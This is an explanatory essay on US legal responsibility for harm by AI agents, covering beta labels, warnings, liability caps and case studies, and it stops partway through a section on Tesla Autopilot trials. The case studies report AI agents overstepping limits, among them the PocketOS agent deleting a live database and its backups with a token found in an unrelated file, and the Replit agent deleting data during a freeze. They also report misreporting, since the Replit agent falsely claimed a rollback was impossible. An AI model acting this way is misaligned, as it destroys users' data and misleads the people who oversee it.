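# Beta Labels, Usage Warnings and Legal Responsibility for Harm by AI Agents

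## How labels, warnings and disclaimers work in law

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions such as running commands, editing files or making purchases, with little or no human approval of each step. The companies that build agents (developers) often release them before they consider them finished. They call the product a "beta", an "experiment" or a "research preview", warn of what may go wrong, and write contract terms that leave the risk with whoever puts the agent to work (the deployer, or the user if that is an individual). When an agent wipes a database or breaks into someone's computer, a court may have to decide who pays. A US court will rely mainly on contract law and on tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm even between people who have no contract. How much the developer's wording matters varies from a great deal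 to almost nothing, depending on the dispute.

### What developers write

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows setting that has its preview label in its name. Microsoft offers the setting as a preview to gather feedback and leaves it off by default. An administrator who turns it on gives agents their own account on the computer and lets them request access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Desktop.

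In a usage warning on the same page, Microsoft says that AI models "occasionally may hallucinate and produce unexpected outputs", and that text an attacker hides in a document or on a screen can override the user's instructions, causing the agent to send out private data or install malware. Users who turn the features on also see a pop-up warning that the features "may impact the performance or security of your device", according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks*.

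OpenAI's disclaimer is blunter. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, OpenAI provides anything in alpha, preview, early access or beta "as-is", without even promising that the customer's content will be safe from loss or damage. In its business terms, OpenAI accepts "no liability arising out of or in connection with Beta Services". That clause was still in place in August 2026, according to *No liability for Beta Services* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

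OpenAI's terms are less severe for its finished services. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI capped each side's total liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The beta clause overrode both the cap and its exceptions, so on paper a business customer's maximum claim fell from a year's fees to zero if the service was labelled "beta". In the same clause, OpenAI acknowledged that beta services had not gone through the same security measures and auditing as its other services.

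OpenAI and Anthropic cap their liability to individual users at small amounts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) set the limit at the greater of $100 and twelve months' fees, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) set it at the greater of $100 and six months' fees. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, however much damage the agent caused. Both companies acknowledge in these terms that some jurisdictions do not allow such limits.

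Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes a tool that lets the Claude model operate a desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. It recommends running the tool in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits what an agent can reach, such as "a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges". It also suggests keeping passwords away from the model and having a human confirm consequential decisions. An earlier page, Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, gave almost the same advice. The tool has since lost its beta label on Anthropic's own platform but the advice remains, so the label evidently reflected the product's commercial stage more than its dangers.

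### Contract terms, warnings and labels do different work

A disclaimer is a contract term, so it binds only the person who accepted the contract, however broadly the developer words it. The same is true of clauses that assign responsibility. OpenAI makes users of its agentic features responsible for the actions those features take on their behalf, and for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". This clause may settle much of the question of responsibility between OpenAI and the user. A stranger whose files the agent destroyed is not bound by it when suing OpenAI, and may also cite it against the user as evidence that the user knew the agent needed supervision.

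A usage warning can affect a tort claim even if the user never agreed to it. If the warning was clear, the injured person will struggle to show that the product was defective because it lacked one, and a user who read it and carried on looks careless. But a warning can also hurt the company that wrote it. Claims about bad design and missing warnings both depend on whether the maker could foresee the risk, and Microsoft's paragraph about hidden instructions leaves little doubt that Microsoft foresaw that risk. Advice to run an agent in a sandbox is also a usage warning, so it can help or hurt the company in the same ways.

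A preview label is evidence of what the developer led people to expect, and a judge or jury can weigh it alongside the advertising, the price and how the product behaved. The label has no fixed legal effect, and no general rule of US law gives products called "beta" a separate standard of care. It may help a developer argue that nobody could reasonably have trusted the agent with a live database, but it may equally help the other side argue that the developer knew the agent was unready and sold it anyway.

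### Negligence, strict liability and the three kinds of defect

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. Strict liability does not require the injured person to prove carelessness. Product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products, has elements of both.

These rules are mostly state law. The nearest thing to a common text is the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1998. It becomes law only where a state's courts adopt it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* divides defects into three categories:

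- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The seller is liable even if it took all possible care.
- A design defect is a foreseeable danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, where leaving out that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. An agent that can delete a live database without asking for confirmation is a candidate.
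- Failure to warn is the lack of reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable danger, again where the omission makes the product not reasonably safe.

Copies of the same software are normally identical, so manufacturing defects should be rare in agents, and most disputes will concern design and warnings. For these disputes, "strict" liability offers claimants much less than it seems to. Steenson (1998), in *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)*, went through the rules section by section and concluded that negligence principles govern design and warning claims, whatever a court calls them. A person harmed by an agent must therefore normally show what the developer should have built or written differently. A good warning does not fully protect a developer who could reasonably have adopted a safer design.

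A court must also decide whether an AI agent is a product. Section 19 of the Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property, includes other things that are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way, and excludes services. Steenson notes that courts have generally refused to impose product liability for the information in a book, although the book itself is a product. An agent that runs on the developer's servers does not fit neatly into any of these categories. If a court decides that it is a service, the injured person can still sue for negligence but cannot rely on the special rules for products.

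A developer that gives a preview away may still face strict liability. Under § 20, a company can count as a distributor even if it supplies products without selling them. According to the commentary that Steenson reports, strict liability covers goods that a business lends as an integral part of its sales or marketing, but not mere conveniences such as a grocer's shopping carts. A free research preview that gathers feedback and future subscribers looks much closer to marketing than to a convenience.

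### When a disclaimer fails

Section 18 of the Restatement is the main limit on disclaimers in product liability. Under this section, a seller's disclaimer, a limit on remedies or a buyer's waiver does not bar or reduce an otherwise valid claim for harm to persons from a new product. For example, if a defective agent controlling a machine crushes the user's hand, a $100 liability cap does not limit the product liability claim, even if the user clicked "I agree". The rule exists because, according to the commentary that Steenson quotes, most consumers lack the information and bargaining power to protect themselves.

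The commentary takes no position on consumers who have full information and real bargaining power, perhaps through an intermediary, and who give up some rights in return for a benefit. A developer could argue that beta testers fit this description because they accept risk in exchange for early access. This argument is weak for an ordinary sign-up page. The commentary's more sympathetic example involves a substitute remedy good enough to justify losing the right to sue, and people who click through standard terms have not bargained for such a remedy.

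Section 18 covers bodily harm only. For damaged property and lost money, the user's position depends much more on contract, where the central text is the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on sales of goods that nearly every state has enacted. A sale normally carries implied warranties, which are promises the law adds even if the seller doesn't write them down. One is the warranty of merchantability, roughly a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. UCC section 2-316 lets a seller exclude these warranties. In California's version, reproduced by FindLaw, a written exclusion of merchantability must mention the word and be conspicuous, which is why software terms contain blocks of capital letters. "As is" or other language that buyers commonly understand in the same way also suffices, unless the circumstances indicate otherwise. It is doubtful that "beta" alone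 would pass that test, and OpenAI does not rely on it but adds "as-is" and lists the warranties it excludes.

Express promises are harder to disclaim. Under the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (2014), New York's text of § 2-316, courts read a promise and a disclaimer as consistent where they reasonably can. Where they cannot, the promise prevails, subject to the rules on which earlier statements count as part of a written contract. A developer that promises in the contract itself that its agent always asks before deleting files cannot easily cancel that promise with a disclaimer later in the same contract.

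Section 2-719 lets the parties limit the buyer's remedy to repair, replacement or a refund. They may also exclude consequential damages, the further losses that follow from a failure, such as lost profits or medical bills, unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair. The New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy* treats an exclusion for personal injury from consumer goods as presumptively unconscionable, but not an exclusion for commercial loss. Businesses therefore have fewer grounds for escaping such terms. If a limited remedy "fail[s] of its essential purpose", the buyer regains the Code's ordinary remedies. ACC Docket gives the example of a seller that promises only to repair a software system and then cannot repair it.

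All of this assumes a sale of goods. When a contract covers both goods and services, Minnesota courts look at its predominant purpose to decide whether the UCC applies. In one case that Steenson describes, a company billed a creamery $34,573 for restoring a well, including $8,329 for a new pump, and the state's supreme court treated the contract as one for services. A subscription to an AI agent that runs on someone else's servers resembles a service at least as much as a good. If the UCC doesn't apply, courts turn to general contract law, where unconscionability is also a limit.

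### The economic loss rule

Tort law protects people and physical property far better than it protects against purely financial loss. Under the economic loss rule, a person who suffers only financial loss can usually recover it only through contract. Section 21 of the Restatement allows recovery for economic loss in a product claim only if the loss results from harm to a person or to property other than the defective product.

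A 1992 Minnesota case, *Lloyd F. Smith Co. v. Den-Tal-Ez*, illustrates the boundary between tort law and the law of sales. An electrical defect in a dental chair started a fire, and the dentist who owned the chair, the building's owner and other tenants sued the makers of the chair and its motor. According to Steenson, the state's supreme court let them claim in tort for the damage to their other property but left the loss of the chair itself to the law of sales.

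The outcome can be very different when there is no fire or injury. In another case in Steenson's survey, four related companies in three-dimensional photography won a $50 million verdict against 3M over faulty film materials. Two of the four had never bought or used the materials. In 1997 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a business could not claim lost profits under the state's warranty statute if it had neither acquired the goods nor suffered physical damage. Such a business often cannot recover anything under tort law either.

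This may be the most important rule for AI agents, because they mostly damage data, accounts and working time. Whether deleted data counts as "property" for this purpose is unsettled, and some statutes are unhelpful. Minnesota's, for example, refers to damage to *tangible* property other than the goods sold.

### Carelessness and accepted risk

A developer can also argue that the injured person was partly to blame. Depending on the state, a user who ignored advice to run an agent in a sandbox and then lost $100,000 because the agent was defective could recover anything from most of the money to none of it.

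Contributory negligence, in its old form, bars the whole claim if the injured person's own carelessness contributed to the harm, so a user who was 1 per cent at fault recovers nothing. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia still apply this rule, though the District makes an exception for pedestrians and cyclists in traffic collisions. The rule is a defence to negligence claims, and courts do not always apply it to strict product liability claims.

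The other states use comparative fault, which divides the loss by percentages. Under the pure form, which California and New York apply, a user who was 70 per cent at fault for a $100,000 loss still recovers $30,000. Under the modified form, a user whose share of the fault reaches a threshold recovers nothing. In Minnesota and many other states, a user who was 50 per cent at fault recovers $50,000, but one who was 51 per cent at fault recovers nothing. In some states, 50 per cent is enough to bar recovery. Small differences in a jury's estimate can therefore change the award substantially. In the 3M case, the plaintiffs' 49 per cent share of the fault reduced $50 million to $25.5 million.

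Assumption of risk is the defence that the injured person knew of the danger and voluntarily accepted it. If the user gave valid express consent to the risk, the claim fails and the user recovers none of the $100,000. If the user only made an unreasonable decision to run a known risk, Minnesota's statute treats that decision as a form of fault, so a user who is 40 per cent at fault recovers $60,000. Misuse of the product also counts as fault. Steenson writes that, in practice, these defences reduce to whether the plaintiff took reasonable care for their own safety.

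Treating a failure to check as fault is a problem for users of agents, because developers tell them to check everything. Anthropic, for example, warns consumers not to rely on an agent's actions without independent confirmation. In *Busch v. Busch Construction* (1977), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a consumer's failure to inspect a product or guard against its defects did not count as fault, because consumers are entitled to rely on a product's safety. Steenson thinks a 1978 statute probably ended that exception. Where failure to check does count as fault, each new warning slightly increases the user's likely share of the blame.

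### Three classes of injured people

The developer's documents protect it best against claims by the user who accepted the terms. The disclaimer and cap apply directly to that user, the warning was on the user's screen, and a jury may find the user careless for ignoring it. Bodily injury is the exception, under § 18. For lost data or lost revenue, the user may well recover no more than the cap.

When a small firm's AI booking agent cancels all its clients' appointments, those clients have a contract with the firm but usually not with the developer. The developer's disclaimer therefore does not bind them, although the firm's own terms may. They see the developer's warnings only if the firm passes them on. Anthropic asks businesses that build computer use into their products to inform end users of the risks and obtain their consent, but customers have not consented if the firm does neither.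 Developers also try to make the firm cover the cost of claims. Under the May 2025 agreement, a business had to reimburse OpenAI for third-party claims related to the applications it had built on OpenAI's services. The firm may also have its own losses. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of a dentist whose patient dies because a manufacturer reversed the gas labels on an anaesthetic machine. The dentist can recover from the seller in tort for the collapse of the practice, because that financial loss followed from physical harm to someone else.

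Third parties are people who never dealt with the developer or the user, such as the owner of a server that an agent attacks or a pedestrian run over by a machine that an agent controls. They accepted no disclaimer, and they can hardly have assumed a risk that nobody told them about. But they must prove negligence or a defect, often without access to the developer's records, and the economic loss rule may bar their claim if they lost only money. If they win against the developer, its terms may allow it to seek reimbursement from the user. Anthropic requires consumers to reimburse it for claims arising from their use of its services, whereas OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations. Such a promise is worth little from an individual with modest savings, so the developer may well bear the cost.

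## Deleted databases and the developer's contract terms

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted its live database and the backups in nine seconds. PocketOS had bought from three suppliers: Anthropic, which developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6; Anysphere, which built Cursor, the agent that ran on the model; and Railway, the cloud host that stored the data. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of the three products was a preview, so the case shows how much risk developers' ordinary terms shift to the customer, even without the harsher terms of a beta clause.

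### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The fullest account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the software. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It needed an API token to do this, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data, which Crane says Railway never made clear. The agent sent a single delete command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and Railway stored the volume's backups inside it, so the command deleted both.

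When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the rules it had broken. This reply is poor evidence of why the agent acted, though headlines called it a confession. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and in the conversation, and can be sycophantic. The command logs and the written rules would matter more in court. The rule the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and Anysphere's lawyers would notice that it did not mention storage.

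On the Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The OECD's incident record, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, lists the outage as 30 hours, which looks like a misreading. Crane wrote that after 30 hours Railway still could not tell PocketOS whether the data was recoverable, and by then customers were working again from the restored backup.

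Railway recovered the data. Crane announced this on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that the company keeps off-site copies in case of disaster and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable.

Crane blamed Anysphere for advertising protections that failed. Anysphere's documentation described "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from destroying live systems. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) noted that Crane put greater blame on Railway for deleting data without confirmation, storing backups with the original data and issuing tokens with unlimited powers. Railway had also promoted a connection for AI agents the day before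 the loss. Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post, but argued that instructions to a model are only advice and that the real limits belong in the host's software.

Abdelwahab conceded much of this. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the web page for managing projects, had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion by direct command took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. Crane wrote that Railway offered no narrower kind of token, while Abdelwahab replied that narrower kinds existed but that the process steered users towards the broadest.

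Another customer had lost a volume through the same command on 13 April. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, that the documentation warned of this and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the dashboard. The reply helps Railway argue that it had warned its customers, but it also helps PocketOS argue that Railway knew about the gap and had left it open.

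### Replit's earlier deletion

Replit lets people build and host software by describing what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was testing Replit's agent. On the ninth day of the test, the agent deleted a database of live records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

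Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund. Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a test could no longer reach real data. It also started work on a planning mode in which the agent can chat but not change anything. Replit supplied the agent, the hosting and the database, so it could fix the fault itself and had no other supplier to blame, whereas each of the three suppliers at PocketOS could blame the other two.

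Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407 and similar state rules, an injured person could not use either company's later repairs to prove negligence or a defect. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs. The injured person could still use them to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company disputes that. PocketOS would have better evidence, because Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions before the loss and the rule does not cover earlier measures. The delay Railway had built for one route could well count as a reasonable alternative design for the other.

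### What the three suppliers' terms provide

Anysphere's *Terms of Service* in force in September 2026 provide Cursor "as is" and make users bear all risks of using its output, but a claim by PocketOS would depend on the wording in force in April. Under a separate clause, users who switch on the feature that runs code without human review assume all the risks, including data loss, and take sole responsibility for safeguards, testing and monitoring. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had switched it on. If it had not, this clause would give Anysphere no defence.

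Anysphere excludes liability for lost profits and other indirect losses, and caps its liability at the greater of six months' fees and $100. The cap applies even if a limited remedy "fails of its essential purpose", in an attempt to block one of the ways the Uniform Commercial Code lets buyers avoid such limits. Customers must sue individually in one of two Texas counties, and must bring state-law claims within two years.

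For businesses, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* exclude liability for lost data, profits and revenue, and cap any other liability at twelve months' fees. Customers must judge whether the model's output suits their purpose and where a human should review it. But PocketOS may never have accepted these terms, because Cursor's users normally pay Anysphere, which pays Anthropic. Unless PocketOS had connected its own Anthropic account, it had no contract with Anthropic. Without a contract, PocketOS would not be bound by the cap, but it would also have no contract claim against Anthropic.

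Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for their backups and warns them not to store their data only on Railway. It excludes liability for the loss or recovery of data and caps other liability at twelve months' fees. Customers without an enterprise agreement are covered by Railway's *Terms of Service*, whose published outline also lists disclaimers, caps on damages and mandatory arbitration. Crane does not say which contract applied to PocketOS.

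An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Anthropic and Railway indemnify business customers against claims that their services infringe intellectual property, but not against claims over deleted data. Anysphere's standard terms give the user no indemnity and require the user to indemnify Anysphere for claims that arise from misuse of Cursor or a breach of the terms.

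A beta label would have made PocketOS's position worse. Both the standard terms and Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*, which covers larger customers, describe beta services as "not for production use" and exclude all liability for them. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for betas to the *lesser* of $1,000 and twelve months' fees, and release Anthropic from any duty to indemnify. A business that pays Anthropic $50,000 a month could therefore recover up to $600,000 for a finished service but only $1,000 for a beta. An earlier version, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* (2025), described betas as "not suitable for production use", which would make it harder for a customer to justify connecting one to a live database. Railway's *Priority Boarding* page only advises caution with beta features on live systems, and its enterprise agreement sets no separate liability limit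 for them.

### A loss of $200,000 under the caps

Suppose that Railway had not recovered the data, that PocketOS had lost $200,000 in rebuilding work, refunds and cancelled subscriptions, and that it had paid each supplier $200 a month for the past year. The caps would then produce these maximum recoveries:

| Supplier | Finished service | Beta service |
|---|---|---|
| Anysphere | $1,200 | $0 |
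| Railway (enterprise agreement) | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Anthropic (if PocketOS was a direct customer) | $2,400 | $1,000 |
| Total | $6,000 | $3,400 |

PocketOS would bear at least $194,000 of the loss, or 97 per cent. It might bear nearly all of the loss, because Railway and Anthropic exclude liability for lost data and lost revenue before the cap applies. Railway's cap would reach $200,000 only for a customer that paid about $16,700 a month.

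PocketOS could not avoid these limits by suing in tort. All three sets of terms also cover negligence claims, and the economic loss rule blocks most claims for purely financial loss anyway. The usual justification is that a business can estimate in advance what a failure would cost and then pay for better terms, insurance or a second copy of its data, whereas a pedestrian cannot make such arrangements with every passing driver.

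To avoid the rule, PocketOS would have to persuade a court that the deleted records were property and that they were separate from the product that failed. PocketOS has a fair argument against Anysphere, because the records were never part of Cursor, but a weaker one against Railway, because storing those records was the service PocketOS had bought.

### What can defeat the terms

The liability limits in Railway's enterprise agreement do not apply to fraud, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. California law governs the agreement, and California courts define gross negligence as the lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. If PocketOS proved gross negligence, it could claim the full $200,000. A jury might still put 40 per cent of the fault on PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where the agent could find it and for having no recent copy elsewhere,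 which would reduce the award to $120,000. But gross negligence would be hard to prove, because Railway had documented how the command behaved and kept off-site copies, which is more than scant care.

Anthropic's and Anysphere's terms contain no such exception for gross negligence, so a customer has to rely on the general law. Section 1668 of California's Civil Code, which would apply to Anthropic's terms, invalidates contracts that excuse a party from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that the section also covers clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury. But an agent's mistake is not wilful injury by its developer, so the section would help a customer only if Anthropic had deceived customers or harmed them on purpose.

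Crane's complaint about Cursor's advertising comes closer to fraud. PocketOS would have to show that Anysphere knew its guardrails did not work as described, and that PocketOS relied on the description. Breach of an express warranty is easier to prove than fraud, and Fortnow and Kim's *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* explains that advertising can create such a warranty. However, Anysphere uses both a no-warranty clause and a clause that makes the written contract the entire agreement, which together may allow a seller to exclude the warranty, according to the paper.

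A business is unlikely to succeed with an unconscionability argument. PocketOS could say that it had no chance to negotiate, but courts generally also require the term itself to be unfairly harsh, and liability caps based on fees are common in business software contracts.

Some statutes restrict unfair terms directly. Fortnow and Kim point to the federal Magnuson–Moss Warranty Act and California's Song-Beverly Act, which limit warranty disclaimers. But these acts protect buyers of consumer goods, and PocketOS bought services for a business. Anysphere's choice of Texas law may help PocketOS more, because the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act protects businesses with assets below $25 million as well as individuals. A customer can waive the act only if it signs a written waiver, has its own lawyer and faces no serious imbalance in bargaining power, so accepting terms on an ordinary sign-up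 page is not enough. Texas courts have upheld liability caps against warranty claims under the act, so PocketOS would have to base its case on deception.

Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 goes further, generally preventing a company from using its standard terms to limit its liability for breach, even to another business, unless the limit is reasonable. When the clause caps liability at a fixed sum, the court considers the company's resources and whether it could have insured itself. The European Union's new product liability rules would not help PocketOS, because they do not cover business losses.

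### The rental firms

The rental firms had a contract with PocketOS but, as far as Crane's account shows, not with any of its suppliers. Their obvious claim is against PocketOS, subject to any limits in its terms. If fifty firms each won $2,000 for a lost Saturday, PocketOS would owe $100,000. None of its three suppliers has promised to cover such claims, and their liability caps would limit what PocketOS could recover from them to $6,000 in total.

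A rental firm could instead sue the suppliers directly. The suppliers' liability caps would not bind the firm, but the economic loss rule could still block its claim. Two California cases suggest how a court might apply the rule. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a county hired a contractor to renovate a building where a restaurant rented space. The work ran late and the restaurant lost business. The California Supreme Court let the restaurant sue the contractor, partly because the work was specifically meant to affect that restaurant. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court rejected claims by businesses that had suffered no injury or property damage but had lost trade when a gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood.

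The rental firms look more like the businesses near the gas leak, because Anysphere and Railway sell to almost anyone and neither designed its service for these firms. The rental firms' best argument is probably that the booking records were their property. If a court accepted that data can be property, the claim would fall outside the rule.

Even if a third party won a claim against Railway, PocketOS could have to pay for it. Railway's enterprise agreement requires a customer to reimburse Railway for third-party claims that result from the customer's negligence, and Railway could argue that PocketOS was negligent in leaving the token in an unrelated file.

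### An unwanted purchase by OpenAI's Operator

A consumer's loss is often too small for the cap to matter. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, as a research preview for subscribers paying $200 a month. The following month Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, asked it to find cheap eggs. Operator bought a dozen through his account with Instacart, a grocery delivery service, for $31.43 including fees and delivery. OpenAI had told users that Operator would ask before making a purchase, and the company acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

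OpenAI's liability cap for individuals is never below $100, so it would not have reduced a claim for $31.43. The preview label would be a more useful defence, because OpenAI supplies previews "as-is". But Fowler could reply that OpenAI had made a specific promise about purchases, which a general disclaimer cannot easily cancel. OpenAI's current terms and Anthropic's consumer terms both make the user responsible for an agent's actions. As written, this would include an unwanted order for eggs.

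Credit card law might not help either. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use counts as unauthorised only if the person who made the charge lacked even apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. Fowler had given Operator access to the account and received the eggs.

Hardly anyone would sue over $31.43. If the same fault affected a million users, a class action would be the natural remedy, but developers restrict class actions too. Fortnow and Kim found that OpenAI's 2023 terms required arbitration and waived class actions unless the user opted out within thirty days.

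### Whether courts should enforce standard-form AI terms

Fortnow, a computer scientist, and Kim, a law professor, propose a much broader remedy than any of these exceptions. Until there are regulations specific to AI, they want courts to refuse to enforce standard-form terms for AI products, except the clauses that license the product and set rules for its use.

Fortnow and Kim argue that people do not meaningfully agree to developers' contract terms. Customers cannot negotiate the terms and rarely read them. In one study they cite, more than 95 per cent of participants did not read the contract. Sales law already balances the interests of buyers and sellers, but companies use unread terms to replace that balance with rules that favour themselves. Companies also release AI products in beta so that the public can help refine them.

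Ordinary software comes with similar terms, but Fortnow and Kim distinguish ChatGPT from Google Sheets, an online spreadsheet. Google also disclaims liability for wrong calculations and lost data, but these errors are rare in Sheets, which mostly carries out the user's commands. ChatGPT produces its own content and is often wrong, so it can cause harm that the user did not initiate. The distinction applies even more strongly to an agent, since nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion.

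If courts adopted the proposal, PocketOS could recover far more. Fortnow and Kim would also apply sales law to AI services where appropriate. Without the disclaimer and the cap, PocketOS could then sue Anysphere for breach of the implied warranty of merchantability and claim its foreseeable losses, in principle all $200,000. Fortnow and Kim also call for strict liability when AI products malfunction, but this would help PocketOS less because the economic loss rule restricts strict liability claims too.

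The main reply is that businesses can protect themselves by negotiating terms, buying insurance and keeping backups. PocketOS knew what its data was worth, but Anysphere did not, and it could not promise to cover a $200,000 loss for a customer paying $200 a month without raising prices for everyone. If courts struck down the caps, developers might refuse small customers or charge them much more.

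Mainly large customers can realistically bargain. Anysphere and Railway offer them separate agreements, but even Anysphere's accepts no liability for betas by default. Insurance is available, but it is easy to buy the wrong policy. Standard US general liability policies exclude lost electronic data, and since January 2026 insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI. A firm like PocketOS would need a cyber policy and would have to check its wording.

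The reply is strongest on backups. A nightly copy with another provider would have cut the gap in PocketOS's data from three months to one day. But cheap services do not always make this easy. In July 2026, a Railway customer reported that Railway's own agent had overwritten a live database (denseflux, 2026, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*). Railway's support bot refused to restore it, replying that "user-initiated actions" included the agent's. The bot told the customer to turn on backups, then replied that the customer's plan did not include them.

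Customers also cannot count on the kind of help that PocketOS received. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asked Railway for the same help after a command inside a database destroyed a business's records. According to the answer marked as the solution, Railway could recover a deleted volume but could not reverse a command inside an intact one.

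The case for enforcing a cap is therefore strongest where the customer could easily have kept a copy of the data, and much weaker where the loss came from a delete command with no undo, because only Railway could have added an undo.

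## Tesla's Autopilot: a beta label and driver warnings before juries

Tesla sold driver-assistance features labelled "beta", told drivers to supervise them, and argued after crashes that the driver was responsible. Developers of AI agents use the same label, warning and argument. Few disputes over agents have come near a verdict, but several US juries have ruled on Tesla's use of them. Most of the Tesla cases concern death or injury, so the liability caps and the economic loss rule that would have hurt PocketOS matter little, and the effect of the label and the warnings is easier to see.

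### What Tesla told drivers

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system on the Society of Automotive Engineers' six-level scale, which means the car can steer and control its speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

Judge Kuntz's opinion in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner* (2025) reproduces the notice that drivers had to accept before first using Autosteer. Tesla wrote that Autosteer did not make the car autonomous and was for highways with a central divider and no cross-traffic. It called the feature a beta "to encourage a higher level of vigilance", and said it would not have used the word for a computer or a phone. The label was therefore itself a usage warning. Tesla's notice contained no exclusion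 of liability, whereas OpenAI attaches one to the word "beta".

### Two California verdicts for Tesla

In 2019 Justine Hsu's Model S swerved into a kerb in the Los Angeles area while Autopilot was on. In *Hsu v. Tesla* she sought more than $3 million, alleging that the airbag had fractured her jaw and knocked out teeth. Tesla replied that its manual warned drivers not to use Autosteer on city streets, and in April 2023 the jury awarded her nothing. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned that the car did not drive itself, and that they blamed driver distraction.

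The *Molander* case went to trial later that year. It was the first trial over a death linked to Autopilot, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. Lee died, and his two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were seriously injured. The plaintiffs asked for $400 million. Tesla argued that Lee had been drinking and that it was unclear whether Autopilot had been on. In October 2023 the jury found by nine votes to three that the car had no manufacturing defect.

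*Hsu* is better evidence than *Molander* that warnings can win a case, because Tesla had warned the person who was injured. The jury decided *Molander* by finding no defect, so it could not help the passengers that they had accepted no notice from Tesla and had not been driving.

### The crash at Key Largo

*Benavides v. Tesla* was the first of these trials in which the victims were outside the car. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S home along a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited his speed to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides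 Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, decided what could go to a jury. Much of the evidence it described favoured Tesla. McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that he, not the car, was responsible for stopping at signs. If he had been watching, he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet. Both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

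The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had made this kind of inattention likely and had done too little to stop it. They relied mainly on three features of the design:

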